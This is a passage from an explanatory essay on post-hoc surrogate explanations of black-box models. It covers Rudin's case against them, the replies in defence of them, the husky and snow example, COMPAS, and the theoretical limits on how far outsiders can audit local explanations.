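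Running the black box on new scenes that satisfy the rule solves this problem. With 100 scenes, the standard error is at most five percentage points, and at 20 seconds per image the test takes about half an hour. In Kim and colleagues' retest, scenes that satisfied one anchor for failures among merging cars had a failure rate of 36.5%, lower than the 38.3% without any rule.

An engineer can test the surrogate's reasons with a few more queries to the system. If a rule requires a close car of a certain model, the engineer can render close cars of other models, then distant cars of that model. If reversing a condition doesn't change the system's output, that condition does not belong in the explanation.

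People sometimes treat an explanation of the model as an explanation of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even with a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the world does. A surrogate may correctly show that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the classifier may be right every time, but snow does not make a dog a husky. Oh and Jin accept such findings as hypotheses to be tested with other evidence.

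### Rudin's argument

These problems lead some researchers to reject surrogates for important decisions. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in a preprint, which a journal published the following year. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the black box. If it were, it would equal the black box, and people could use the explanation alone.
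2. An explanation that is not completely faithful misleads. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who cannot tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
3. Closer agreement does not solve this, because the explanation may match the outputs by using different features.
4. Readable models often predict as well as black boxes, so giving up the black box often costs nothing.

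Rudin therefore considers a rule that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task.

A famous example of the claim about different features is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had a weight even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A straight line fits a curved effect of age badly, and because race is correlated with age in the data, it can account for part of the resulting error. The linear model could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin suggests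 calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The claim that readable models do as well as black boxes is strongest for tables of meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin argues more generally that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is probably simple. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a simple model exists in a given case, or that anyone can find it.

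The evidence is thinner for images. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The comparisons actually produce the decision, but another neural network computes them. A user can see that two throats were judged similar, but not whether this was because of their colour or their shape.

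A surrogate built on scene features can in principle be fully faithful without making the original system unnecessary, so the argument that a faithful explanation would replace the original does not apply to it. Suppose a rule perfectly predicts when a detector will miss a car, based on the car's distance and model. The rule could not replace the detector in a vehicle, because applying it requires knowing where the car is, which is what the detector is for. The objections about partial agreement and different features still apply to such surrogates.

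### Replies to Rudin

Defenders of surrogates mostly deny that a surrogate is misleading just because it isn't completely faithful. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares surrogates to the simplified models that scientists routinely use. These models can be useful if people test them and know where they depart from the truth. This is a fair answer to the 90% example, because a surrogate that fails on a known tenth of scenes, such as those with pedestrians, is much safer than one that fails on an unknown tenth.

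*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an approximate explanation can still help doctors predict a system's behaviour and judge its outputs. It cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the AI's output came with a heatmap. Studies with neurosurgeons and emergency physicians found no clear gain from heatmaps, so the benefit depends on the task. The paper also points out that human experts often give reasons that differ from how they reached their judgement, and people rely on them anyway.

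An example in one of their footnotes shows the limit of that comparison. A manager cites lack of money when rejecting an upgrade but is really worried about their own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the decision. The snow surrogate has the same defect, because it predicts well only until someone acts on the reasons it gives.

Readable models also need checking. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that many models designed to explain themselves later turned out to give unfaithful explanations. Its main example is attention weights, which some people had read as a record of what a network relied on. The concept bottlenecks whose named features also carried extra information are another example. These cases weaken Rudin's contrast between readable models and black boxes, though the contrast still holds for a three-rule model that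 a person can run by hand.

The most practical reply is that people often cannot replace the system. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) lists as an advantage of explanations added later that they leave an established network and its accuracy unchanged. An investigator who wants to know why a car hit a lorry has to explain the detector that was in the car. A better detector would prevent future crashes but would not explain this one. Customers of a vision service also cannot rebuild the model, though they can stop paying for it. Rudin's argument is about which systems to deploy and leaves open how to study those already in use. Rudin even grants that an explanation would have revealed that one network was reading the word "portable" on chest X-rays instead of the medical content.

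### How hard is it to audit local explanations?

The replies assume that someone can check the explanations. Model owners can mislead surrogate explainers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that anyone who doesn't want to give owners discretion should favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data an outsider would need for such a check. In their setting, a company gives each person, such as a job applicant, a decision and a local explanation. The recipients pool this information, but they cannot see the model or choose its inputs.

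An explanation for input $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the black box there. Its error is the share of cases in the region where the two disagree:

$$L(x)=P\bigl(g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr).$$

The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have an error above some threshold $\gamma$. How hard this is depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the data that falls inside any explanation's region. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, a sample of a thousand applicants would probably include nobody else from the smallest region, so the auditor would have nothing to compare that explanation with.

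The theorem makes this precise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be fixed constants. For any auditing method and almost any distribution of data, there are a classifier and a set of explanations such that, with

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

cases, the auditor's estimate falls outside the tolerance at least a third of the time. The number of cases needed therefore grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. This is a worst case, and some classifiers may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method whose data needs grow as $1/\lambda$, so large regions make an audit feasible.

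The region that an explanation covers tends to be tiny when the data have many dimensions. In one example with data on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. In 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion, and images have far more dimensions. LIME's explanation of a photograph is meant for altered copies of that photograph, and hardly any other real picture would fall in its region.

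Rules on scene features can be much easier to audit. A rule that covers 7% of street scenes applies to about 70 of every 1,000 photographs, enough for a rough check if someone has labelled the features. An auditor who can send their own images to the system is also better off than the theorem assumes, because they can create as many images inside the region as they need. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no alternative for outsiders without such access other than appointing an auditor who has more access to the model.

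They also stress that passing the audit is only a minimum requirement, because the audit compares outputs. In the snowy town, the snow surrogate would pass with no errors.
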